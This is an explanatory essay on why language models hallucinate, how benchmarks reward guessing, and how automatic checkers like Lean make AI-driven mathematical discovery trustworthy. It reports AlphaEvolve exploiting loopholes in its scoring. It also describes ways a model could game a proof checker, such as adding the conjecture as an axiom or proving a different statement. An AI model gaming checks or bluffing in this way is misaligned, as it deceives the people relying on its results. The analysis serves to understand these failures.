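Alan Turing devised a method for estimating the chance that the next statement is new, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the share of statements that appear exactly once, which here is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20 per cent. The method works because the next statement, once added to the other 1,000, is new only if it appears once among all 1,001. Each of the 1,001 is equally likely to have come last, so the chance that the last one is new is the expected share that appear once.

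A model that predicts this supply well must therefore reserve about 20 per cent of its probability for birthdays it has not seen. When it writes, about 20 per cent of its statements will give such birthdays, and since it can only guess the date, 364 out of 365 of these will be false. Its hallucination rate will be

0.20 × 364/365 = 19.9 per cent

Kalai and Vempala's general result has the form

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small error terms

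Here, a model counts as calibrated if, roughly, statements it gives a certain probability appear about that often in real text. A model that only repeated its training statements would never hallucinate, but it would be badly miscalibrated, because it would give no probability to statements about people who weren't in its training data.

Pretraining discourages this. The usual penalty for each piece of text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model reserves a share m for new people, the part of its average penalty that depends on m is

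−0.2 × ln(m) − 0.8 × ln(1 − m)

This is lowest at m = 0.2, where it is 0.50. It is 0.93 at m = 0.01 and infinite at m = 0. Better reasoning would not change the result, because the fallibility comes from limited data. Kalai and Vempala expect even an ideal, superintelligent model to hallucinate if its goal is to predict text accurately.

The bound covers only arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from the rest of the data. Sums follow rules, so a model has no statistical reason to get them wrong. It also has no statistical reason to invent article titles, because most titles appear many times in a large collection of text. Chatbots did invent titles, though, and lawyers who trusted a chatbot's made-up court cases had to pay a $5,000 fine. Something other than the bound must explain these errors, perhaps the limit on how much a model can store.

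The result also assumes that no fact unseen by the model is far more probable than the other unseen facts. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version without this assumption has an error term that grows with the training collection, until the bound no longer rules anything out.

"Calibrated" here refers to how well a model predicts documents, not to the usual match between stated confidence and accuracy. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" when asked for an obscure birthday predicts documents poorly, because they seldom contain such admissions. Its stated confidence may still match its accuracy perfectly, so the theorem does not imply that a system calibrated in the usual sense must hallucinate.

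### Generating and recognising true statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to other kinds of error and to models that can say "I don't know". As an opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

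Their main idea is that generating true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from real text and half are falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test. If there are E possible falsehoods, we count the model as accepting a statement when it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. We can then connect its mistakes on the test with its mistakes in writing:

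1. Suppose the model accepts a share a of the falsehoods. Each of these has a probability above 1/E, so together they have a probability above a. The model will write one of them at least that often.
2. Suppose it rejects true statements that make up a share b of real text. If it is calibrated, the statements it rejects also make up about b of what it writes. True ones can account for only a little of this, because there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest must be false.
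3. The model therefore writes falsehoods at a rate of at least about a + b. Its error rate on the test is (a + b) ÷ 2, because half the test is true and half is false.

A model's error rate in writing statements is at least about twice its error rate in recognising which statements are true, minus the ratio of true statements to false ones and minus the model's miscalibration.

In the birthday example, the best policy on the test is to accept the dates seen in training and reject all others. This wrongly rejects a fifth of the true statements, or 10 per cent of the whole test. Doubling that gives the 20 per cent we found before.

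The connection is useful because researchers have studied errors of recognition for decades and know many causes besides missing data. One cause is a model unsuited to the task. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. It reads text in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than in letters. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The mistake came from the model's design, and a better design removed it. But no design will let a model read a well-encrypted message without the key, because the computation would take too long.

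### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scoring, a guess with any chance of being right does better on average than admitting ignorance. A model that answers "1 January" for 365 people whose birthdays it has never seen can expect to gain about one point. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

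They propose to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the rule in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. Under the formula we used for James and Clifford, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above W ÷ (R + W), where R is the value of being right and W is the loss from being wrong. Here R is 1 and W is t/(1 − t), so R + W is 1/(1 − t) and W ÷ (R + W) is t. The model should therefore answer only when its confidence is above t.

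A threshold of 0.75 makes the penalty 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 instead of 3 for the first, which is a slip.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score at t = 0.75 | Expected score at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −0.2 | −2.0 |
| 80% | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A model that is 80 per cent confident in an answer should give it under the first rule and abstain under the second. The evidence can't determine what the threshold should be, just as it can't determine the boldness in Levi's rule.

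Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school exams have used them. Kalai and colleagues add that a test's instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering. Otherwise, a model that often abstains and one that often guesses will each score best under different penalties, and nobody can say which is better. If the threshold is stated, a single model can adapt to any of the penalties. They also want the penalties added to the tests that developers already compete on, including programming tests, because a separate test for hallucination would have little influence.

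Their case rests on incentives and the survey of ten tests, and includes no experiment in which a change of scoring changed how a model behaved. The remedy also suits some tasks better than others. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, agrees that scoring without penalties encourages models to attempt everything, but notes that attempts that may fail are useful in work such as writing new software features. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works. Someone who asks for a date usually can't check it without looking it up, which removes most of the benefit of asking the model.

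### How often current models guess

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced Artificial Analysis's own test of factual knowledge, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, the hallucination rate is

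wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted)

The rate leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one. A rate of 50 per cent therefore does not mean that half of the model's answers are false.

The rates differ widely between models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

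The company also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. We can use these figures to estimate the share of all questions each model got wrong, and what it would have scored with the larger penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Share of its answers that were right | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
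| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 96% | 46 | 42 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 93% | 54 | 44 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 79% | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 87% | 67 | 43 | −29 |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a hallucination rate of about 57 per cent, close to that of GPT-6.2 Astra, but only 12 per cent of its answers to the whole test were wrong, because it is right so often that it has few questions left to guess on. With a penalty of 1, it is clearly the best of the four models. With a penalty of 3, it is about level with the two Gemini models, and with a penalty of 9, Argon is well ahead. The last two columns may be unfair to the models that guess more, which might have abstained more often if their instructions had included those penalties.

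Argon had a low error rate, but it gave no full answer to about half the questions. Carbon answered 10 per cent more of the questions correctly, but it also answered more of them wrongly, about 5 per cent compared with Argon's 2 per cent.

A model's settings can matter as much as which model it is. Carbon's rate of 11 per cent is for its "high" setting, which allows it more reasoning before it answers. On "medium", its rate is 4 per cent, the same as Argon's. Users can produce this difference by changing a setting, so it is not a law of intelligence.

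The choice of test matters even more. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, then changed it to 2 per cent the same afternoon. Artificial Analysis measured 50 per cent for the same model. Artificial Analysis uses hard questions and leaves out correct answers when calculating the rate, so its figure is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user will see a falsehood.

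Some scoring has already moved in the direction Kalai and colleagues recommend. Artificial Analysis now gives accuracy on this test 10 per cent of the weight in its overall ranking of models, and avoiding hallucination another 5 per cent, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and leaves 20 blank. It earns 6 points for accuracy and 2.5 for avoiding hallucination, or 8.5 out of 15. Suppose it then guesses at ten of the blanks and gets seven right. Those guesses would raise its score on an ordinary test, but here its total falls to 8.2, because its accuracy rises only to 67 per cent while its hallucination rate goes from 50 to 70 per cent.

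### Validity and breadth

A model can also avoid falsehoods by keeping to a small range of safe statements. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, studied a mathematical version of this as a game. An opponent secretly chooses a language, defined as an infinite set of strings, from a numbered and possibly infinite list. The opponent reveals the language's strings one by one, eventually reaching each of them, and a generator must keep producing unrevealed strings from the same language. The generator succeeds if all its outputs are valid after some finite point. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a single method succeeds for every such list.

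This is surprising because working out which language the opponent chose sounds easier, but is usually impossible. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) traces that result to E. Mark Gold, who showed in 1967 that no method can identify the language even for some simple families of languages.

For example, suppose the secret set is either all whole numbers, including the negative ones, or all whole numbers from some negative floor upwards. The opponent has revealed 5, −2, 8 and 0. The generator can safely answer 9, because every candidate set that contains 8 also contains 9. It can continue with 10, 11, 12 and so on for ever without finding out where the floor is. Each of these answers is a deduction from the list of candidates. Answering −3 would be a leap, because the floor may be −2.

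The obvious method, producing strings from the first candidate on the list that fits the examples, can fail. If "all whole numbers" comes first, it will fit whatever the opponent reveals, and the generator may keep producing numbers below the floor. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method, which arranges candidates that fit the examples in a chain, each inside the one before, and produces strings from the last one it has reached. After enough examples, the chain includes the true language. Every later candidate lies inside that language, so the outputs are valid.

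Their theorem does not establish when the errors stop. But when the list of candidates is finite, another of their methods needs only a fixed number of examples that depends only on the list, as Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) explain in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit*.

The generator that answers 9, 10, 11 is always right, but it never produces −1, which is also valid. Researchers call a severe loss of variety like this "mode collapse". Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether a generator must give up breadth to be valid. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that it must for many families of languages. For those families, a generator that goes beyond its examples will either keep producing invalid strings or miss some valid ones.

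We can prove this for the numbers. Suppose a generator claims to settle eventually on exactly the right set, whichever it is. The opponent can defeat it as follows:

1. The opponent reveals numbers from −1 upwards until the generator is ready to produce all of those and nothing lower. If that never happens, the opponent carries on, and the generator has failed for a floor of −1.
2. The opponent then reveals −2 and continues with numbers from −2 upwards, until the generator has settled on that set.
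3. The opponent reveals −3 and repeats the procedure for ever, lowering the floor each time.

By the end the opponent has revealed every whole number, so the secret set was "all whole numbers". But the generator settled on a floor infinitely many times, and each time its output was too narrow. A faster computer would not help, because the problem is one of logic. As Hume would have recognised, no finite list of examples shows whether a lower number is still to come.

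Kalavasis and colleagues' result concerns covering every valid string with no errors in the long run. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) examines generators that may make some errors and miss some valid strings. For every permitted error rate, there is a family of languages that a generator can produce at that rate but at no lower one. The same holds for every combination of error rate and breadth. It is not yet known when a generator can gain breadth by accepting more error, and the theorem does not give a rate for English or for chemistry.

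The theorem doesn't show that a chatbot which hallucinates less must be less original. In the game, every output counts as an assertion, so the generator can't offer −3 as a conjecture or ask someone to check it, as a chatbot could. A chatbot can also produce some new true statements without being able to produce every true one. The theorem does apply to a system that must cover a whole subject, including the parts its examples leave uncertain, and present everything it produces as fact.

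### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, contrary to articles in *Nature* and *Scientific American* that say chatbots will never stop hallucinating. They describe a simple program that never hallucinates. It uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and a calculator to do sums like 3 + 8. It responds "I don't know" to anything else.

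The two sides are mostly describing different machines, one that must always answer and one that may abstain. A model that must guess the birthday of someone who never appeared in its data will be wrong 364 times in 365, however well it reasons. If it may abstain, it need not be wrong at all, which the proofs from computability also allow. Failure is still inevitable if "I don't know" counts as failure, but that answer leaves users free to look elsewhere, whereas they may act on a false one.

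The database program is a poor guide to building a useful assistant, though, because it only looks things up and calculates. It makes no leaps, so it could never suggest a diagnosis or a scientific hypothesis. A system that does make leaps can reduce its errors, but not eliminate them, by answering only when its confidence is above a threshold. If a well-calibrated model answers only when it is more than 90 per cent sure, and its confidence in those answers is spread evenly between 90 and 100 per cent, about 5 per cent of them will be wrong. Raising the threshold to 99 per cent would cut that to about 0.5 per cent, but the model would answer fewer questions.

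Abstaining at the right moments also requires a model to detect its own uncertainty, and there is some evidence that models can. The base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions, but post-training made them less accurate. The model had this information before developers trained it to be an assistant, so the added fallibility looks like a result of their design choices.

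Repeating a question can also help identify unreliable answers. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for one birthday were a clear sign of guessing, and a system that compared them could have abstained. Comparing answers works less well when a model makes the same mistake each time, as it may if its training documents repeat a popular misconception.

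## AI discovery by guessing and checking, since 2023

A model that can't detect when it is guessing can still be useful if something else rejects its bad guesses. Since 2023, researchers have paired language models with automatic checkers, and these systems have made discoveries in mathematics.

### FunSearch

In 2023 Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced Google DeepMind's FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. One problem they gave FunSearch was to find large "cap sets". A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to zero in every position. Totals of 3 and 6 also count as zero. For n = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 02 would spoil it, because 00, 01 and 02 add up to 03, which counts as 00.

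For n = 8 there are 6,561 lists, and nobody knows how large a cap set can be. There are far too many collections to try them all, so FunSearch works as follows:

1. People write a program that builds a cap set by adding lists in order of priority and skipping any that would break the rule. They leave the part that sets the priorities almost blank. They also write a checker that scores the finished set by its size.
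2. A language model receives two of the better versions of the missing part and writes a new one.
3. The checker runs the new version. It discards any version that crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid result, and scores the rest.
4. The system stores the version with its score and goes back to step 2.

After roughly a million proposals, FunSearch had found a cap set of 512 lists for n = 8, larger than any known before. The set is easy to verify. For any two lists, exactly one other list would bring the total to zero, so the checker only has to look for that list in the set. The 512 lists make 130,816 pairs, which a computer can go through almost instantly. The model's bad proposals therefore waste computing time but never end up in the results.

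Most attempts still failed. According to the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. On a related problem, two of five runs succeeded, and finding a solution took about two million programs. When the researchers replaced the language model with random changes to the programs, 50 million programs didn't produce a solution. The model's guesses were usually wrong, but like those of the physicist in Peirce's argument, they were far better than chance.

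FunSearch also wrote rules for packing items into as few bins as possible when the items arrive one at a time. In all ten runs its rule beat the two standard ones, using about 0.4 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the standard rules used about 4 per cent more. But this check is weaker than the one for cap sets, because it only measures how well a rule did on simulated items. Anyone who uses that rule for next year's parcels is making a leap by assuming it will work as well on them.

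### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, uses the same loop with stronger models. It can rewrite whole programs of several hundred lines, and it needs thousands of proposals where FunSearch needed millions. It can also test each program on easy cases first, so bad ones use little computing time. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, from 1969, needed 49. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent.

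A search like this is only as reliable as its checker. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which it exploited loopholes in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Some problems, for example, require a function that is never negative, but a checker can test only a sample of numbers. The function (x − ½)² − 0.1 is positive at every whole number but negative at ½, so a checker that tested only whole numbers would pass it. The longer a search runs, the more likely it is to find such a loophole, and a high score then keeps the bad answer in the pool.

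One way to close the gap is to follow the search with a proof. Georgiev and colleagues did this for Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. They wanted small ones in a grid with p points on each side, where p is prime. AlphaEvolve proposed a three-dimensional construction after testing it on many primes. As with the first five circles and the doubling rule, the pattern might have failed at the next prime. A second AI system, Deep Think, then wrote a proof covering every prime of a certain type, and a third, AlphaProof, translated a proof of this kind into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The four-dimensional proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

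People also help with the guessing. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed only a few hours to set up a problem, but AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. In one case, telling it that a better answer existed was enough for it to find one. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring that would steer AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions. So some of the narrowing of guesses that Peirce credited to instinct comes from the user.

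### How many attempts fail

Announcements of AI discoveries rarely mention the attempts that failed. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not." To find a success rate, researchers have to choose the problems in advance and report the results on all of them.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left a large supply of suitable problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand of them. In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind tried its research agent, Aletheia, on the 700 that the website still marked as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, and includes an AI verifier that reads them and rejects those it judges wrong. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give the results:

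| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers that passed the AI verifier | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Answers that also seemed to be new | 5 |

The AI verifier had passed all 200 answers, but human graders found that 137 of them (68.5 per cent) were fundamentally flawed, so its approval was poor evidence that a proof was right. It had also rejected another 488 answers, which saved the mathematicians from reading them. Nobody graded those, so some may have been correct.

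Another 50 answers validly proved something other than what Erdős had intended, either because of how the question was written or because of how Aletheia interpreted it. Checking whether the remaining answers were new was the slowest part of the work. The count of new solutions fell from a high of nine to five as the team and outside experts found earlier solutions in the literature. Feng and colleagues thought that none of the five would make a research paper by itself, and that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard.

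AI soon solved harder problems. In May 2026, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom had criticised the use of his website to measure AI progress, but he called this and two other solutions a "watershed moment".

In a test that June, four AI systems tried ten problems that mathematicians had already solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) reports that at least two expert referees graded each of the 39 solutions. Seven of the ten problems had a solution that received at least one passing grade. The referees often found meticulous detail in the routine parts of a solution but little explanation of the hardest step, which was described as standard or attributed to a paper that didn't contain it. A reader who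 checks only a few steps of such a proof could easily miss the gap.

For their own test, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting conjectures still open in August 2026. They gave five models one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, and accepted only proofs that a computer had checked. GPT-6 Astra solved only two of the 68 and the other models solved none, but the test produced no false theorems. On 65 of the remaining conjectures, Astra spent the budget without producing a valid proof. It produced a valid proof of the other one, but the proof cost too much to count.

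With repeated attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. One of the five, posed in 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra disproved this by showing that the largest number can be below any fraction of 2^n, however small, if n is large enough. It succeeded in two of its four attempts on this problem.

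### What a proof checker guarantees

Someone who writes a proof in Lean has to spell out every step. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the steps before it. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and whether the idea came from insight or the thousandth random attempt. Because the kernel rejects proofs with invalid steps, even a model that often makes mistakes can produce theorems that people can trust.

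A model pushed to succeed might still get around the kernel by adding the conjecture as an axiom, redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial, or proving a slightly different statement. Adamczewski and Bloom used a program called Comparator, which rejects all three tricks and checks every proof with a fresh copy of the kernel. People still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment in which they run. They also have to trust that the axioms are consistent, which Gödel showed the axioms can't prove.

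A checker can't confirm that the formal statement means what people intended, which is its most important limitation. For example, in ordinary arithmetic, (n − 1) + 1 = n for every whole number n from 0 upwards. But Lean's natural numbers don't include negative ones, and Lean defines 0 − 1 as 0. When n is 0, the left side is therefore 1, so Lean would accept a proof that the statement is false. That proof would be correct, but it wouldn't apply to ordinary subtraction.

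This has caused trouble with one of Erdős's problems, which concerns the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. That share may not approach a fixed value as more numbers are counted, so mathematicians define density in several ways. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, an AI agent disproved part of the problem under one definition and proved it under another, and the question is still open under a third. Feng and colleagues describe another case, in which the website had copied Erdős's wording accurately but Erdős himself had misstated the problem.

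People therefore need to read the formal statement and the definitions it relies on, but not the proof. In an extreme example, Anthropic's Claude models spent eleven days writing a Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles had first proved in the 1990s. People sometimes commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was one line stating the theorem. Claude wrote all the intermediate statements. A badly chosen one could waste time but couldn't make the kernel accept a false conclusion. The line stating the theorem is easy to read because the theorem is about adding powers of whole numbers. A formal claim about how fast a program runs is harder to read because it must also define what counts as a step.

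Good work can also fail to pass a checker. Most of mathematics has never been translated into Lean, so a model may have a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean without first formalising the theorems it depends on. Adamczewski and Bloom think that, for this reason, their scores may substantially underestimate the models' mathematical ability. Checking a proof also can't show whether the theorem is new or important.

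### The 3SUM and shortest-path hypotheses

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two hypotheses that computer scientists had relied on for decades. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the first hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. The new method takes about n^1.9992. The second hypothesis made the same claim about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, and the paper lowered that exponent from 3 to 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the 3SUM improvement saves only about 1 per cent of the steps, even before overheads, but it is enough to disprove the hypothesis and several others with it.

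The hypotheses were themselves leaps. After decades of searching without finding a method that lowered the exponent, researchers inferred that none existed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried a similar approach with different algebraic identities, without success. They write that the evidence for one closely related hypothesis "seemed good".

Anthropic's Claude discovered the algorithm. The two authors then worked to understand it, simplified and strengthened it, and took full responsibility for the paper, while Claude verified the main results in Lean. Lean's kernel did the final checking, which eases the concern that the same AI produced both the discovery and the formal proof. Other researchers could also examine the argument, and *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month.

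### Whether AI makes abductive leaps

Some critics had argued that machines couldn't make this kind of leap at all. In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson claimed that AI had only ever used deduction, in programs with hand-written rules, and induction, in machine learning. According to TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, Larson holds that the three kinds of inference are formally distinct, so deduction and induction cannot be combined to produce abduction. He thought attempts to do so were "always doomed to fail", and that faster computers and more data would not help.

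The three are different forms of argument, but this doesn't limit what a machine trained by induction can write. A language model trained to predict text can produce a hypothesis that appears nowhere in that text. To disprove Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart, OpenAI's model used a construction from algebraic number theory, a subject that seems remote from distances in a plane. Solutions like this may recombine known ideas, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, but Peirce thought human hypotheses did too.

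However, the results in mathematics don't refute Larson's main concern, which was common sense in open-ended situations. In TechTalks' example, someone sees a wet street on a sunny day, rules out rain because the pavement is dry, and then notices a street-cleaning lorry. No program scores a million such guesses. Finding a large cap set also doesn't explain a surprising fact, so it is abduction only in the loose sense of making a fruitful guess.

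Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, accept that language models produce plausible hypotheses but deny that this is abduction. They argue that a model continues text using patterns learned from people's explanations. Given the word "smoke", it writes "fire" because the two words often occur together, whereas a person infers that something is burning. They say that models generate hypotheses without testing them against reality, and that adding other systems to test them "only proves the point".

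Their description of an unaided model is a good reason not to trust its first answer. But a model that doesn't test its answers may still be performing abduction, because Peirce treated testing as a separate, later stage. A person who suggests an explanation and leaves someone else to test it has still made an abduction.

Floridi and colleagues also argue that models do well on problems that resemble their training data, and that "the facade can crack" on truly new ones. The results of 2026 count against this, since nobody had published solutions to those problems for the models to copy. No list of successful guesses can settle their other claim, that a reasoner must understand what its hypothesis means, because the same words could come from a reasoner with or without understanding. Floridi and colleagues accept that a model's hypothesis may be identical to a person's. How the hypothesis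 arose matters little to someone deciding whether to test it.

### Where checking is weak

Most questions have no automatic checker like Lean. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can't handle tasks that need experiments by hand, because its attempts must be scored automatically. Even in mathematics, most open problems call for a general proof rather than an object that a short program can test.

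Research on AI safety is a harder case, because nobody can quickly test whether a proposed project will be useful. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models judge such proposals by comparing their choices on 92 pairs with those of experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people.

Checking whether a question is worth asking is harder still. Bloom picked the 68 conjectures himself, and he and Adamczewski call the choice "a very personal and subjective judgement". They also cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds discovering the right statement much harder than proving it. Expert referees can judge more than correctness, and in the June test they also considered how new and how well explained each solution was. But their verdicts are subjective too, and experts have to repeat the work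 for every new system.

A proof can also be correct without anyone understanding it. Bloom wrote informal explanations of Astra's five solutions, but he and Adamczewski say that mathematicians have not yet properly "digested" them. If nobody understands a proof, it is hard to use its ideas elsewhere or to notice that the statement it proves is not quite the one people wanted.

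## When a fallible reasoner's answer deserves belief

Few answers outside mathematics can be checked as strictly as a formal proof. People usually have to decide whether to believe an answer that has passed a weaker test, or that several models agree on. How strongly they should believe it depends on how often the source is right and how well the test separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Answers that have passed a check

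Suppose an AI system proposes 10,000 answers and 5 per cent of them are right. A checker passes 95 per cent of the right answers and 2 per cent of the wrong ones. It therefore passes 475 of the 500 right answers and 190 of the 9,500 wrong ones, so about 71 per cent of the 665 answers that pass are right.

In general, let r be the share of the generator's answers that are right, s the share of right answers that pass, and f the share of wrong answers that pass. Then

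chance that an answer which passed is right = r·s ÷ (r·s + (1 − r)·f)

If the checker passed only 0.01 per cent of wrong answers, about one wrong answer would get through along with the 475 right ones. The chance that an accepted answer was right would rise to 99.8 per cent, even though the generator was no more reliable than before. With the original checker, the generator would have to be right 91 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent to get the same result.

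Odds make the reason easier to see. The odds that an answer is right start at r to 1 − r, and passing the check multiplies them by s ÷ f. Here they start at 1 to 19. The first checker multiplies them by 47.5, which gives 2.5 to 1, and the second multiplies them by 9,500, which gives 500 to 1. If s and f are equal, passing the check doesn't change the odds. The first five circles are such a check for anyone choosing between the doubling rule and the correct formula.

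The hit rate r also varies between questions. If the system can't answer a question at all, every answer that passes is wrong, and repeated attempts make it more likely that one will pass. If each checker judges 100 wrong answers independently, the first has an 87 per cent chance of passing at least one, and the second has a 1 per cent chance. An answer that passes after many failures therefore deserves less trust, unless the checker is very strict.

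People rarely know f, but they can grade a sample of the answers that passed. When mathematicians graded 200 such answers from Aletheia to Erdős's problems, 63 were technically correct, so such an answer had about a 32 per cent chance of being right. The figure applies only to similar questions and the same version of the system.

### Reliable wholes from unreliable parts

Many answers depend on a long series of steps, and the chance of a mistake grows with each one. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a process has a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 independent steps without a mistake (0.99^100), but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing 1,000. To have an even chance of completing a million steps without a mistake, it could average only about one mistake per 1.4 million steps.

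Voting can reduce the error at each step. Suppose three independent voters are each right 90 per cent of the time. All three are right 72.9 per cent of the time and exactly two are right 24.3 per cent, so the majority is right 97.2 per cent of the time. But if each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right 35 per cent of the time.

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, studied machines in which the part that counts the votes can fail too. (He gave the work as lectures and published it in 1956.) If each of three inputs is wrong with probability η and the counting part fails with probability ε, the output is wrong with probability

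ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the chance that at least two of the inputs are wrong, which is 2.8 per cent when η is 10 per cent. If the machine repeats the vote at every stage, its error rate settles at a low level as long as ε is below 1/6 (about 10 per cent, for example, when ε is 8 per cent). If ε is 1/6 or more, the error rate drifts towards 50 per cent and the output becomes worthless.

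This design can never be more reliable than its last part, and the number of parts triples with each step. Von Neumann calculated that for 160 steps it would need more parts than there are electrons in the universe. His better design carries each signal on a bundle of lines. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its lines are active and "no" if at most 7 per cent are. With parts that fail once in 200 operations, the chance of a malfunction is about 3 per cent for a bundle of 1,000 lines, about five in a million for 5,000 lines, and a few in ten billion for 10,000.

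A system can therefore be far more reliable than any of its parts. But the calculation assumes that errors on different lines are independent, so von Neumann randomly scrambled the lines between stages. He warned that without this, errors might grow instead of cancelling out.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied the idea of voting to language models. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs it takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Their system works as follows:

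1. It treats every move as a separate task. The model, a small one called GPT-4.1-mini, receives only the strategy, the current position and the previous move.
2. It asks for the same move repeatedly and discards any response that is very long or in the wrong format, since these are more often wrong.
3. It accepts a move once that move has three more votes than any other.

If the model is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

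1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

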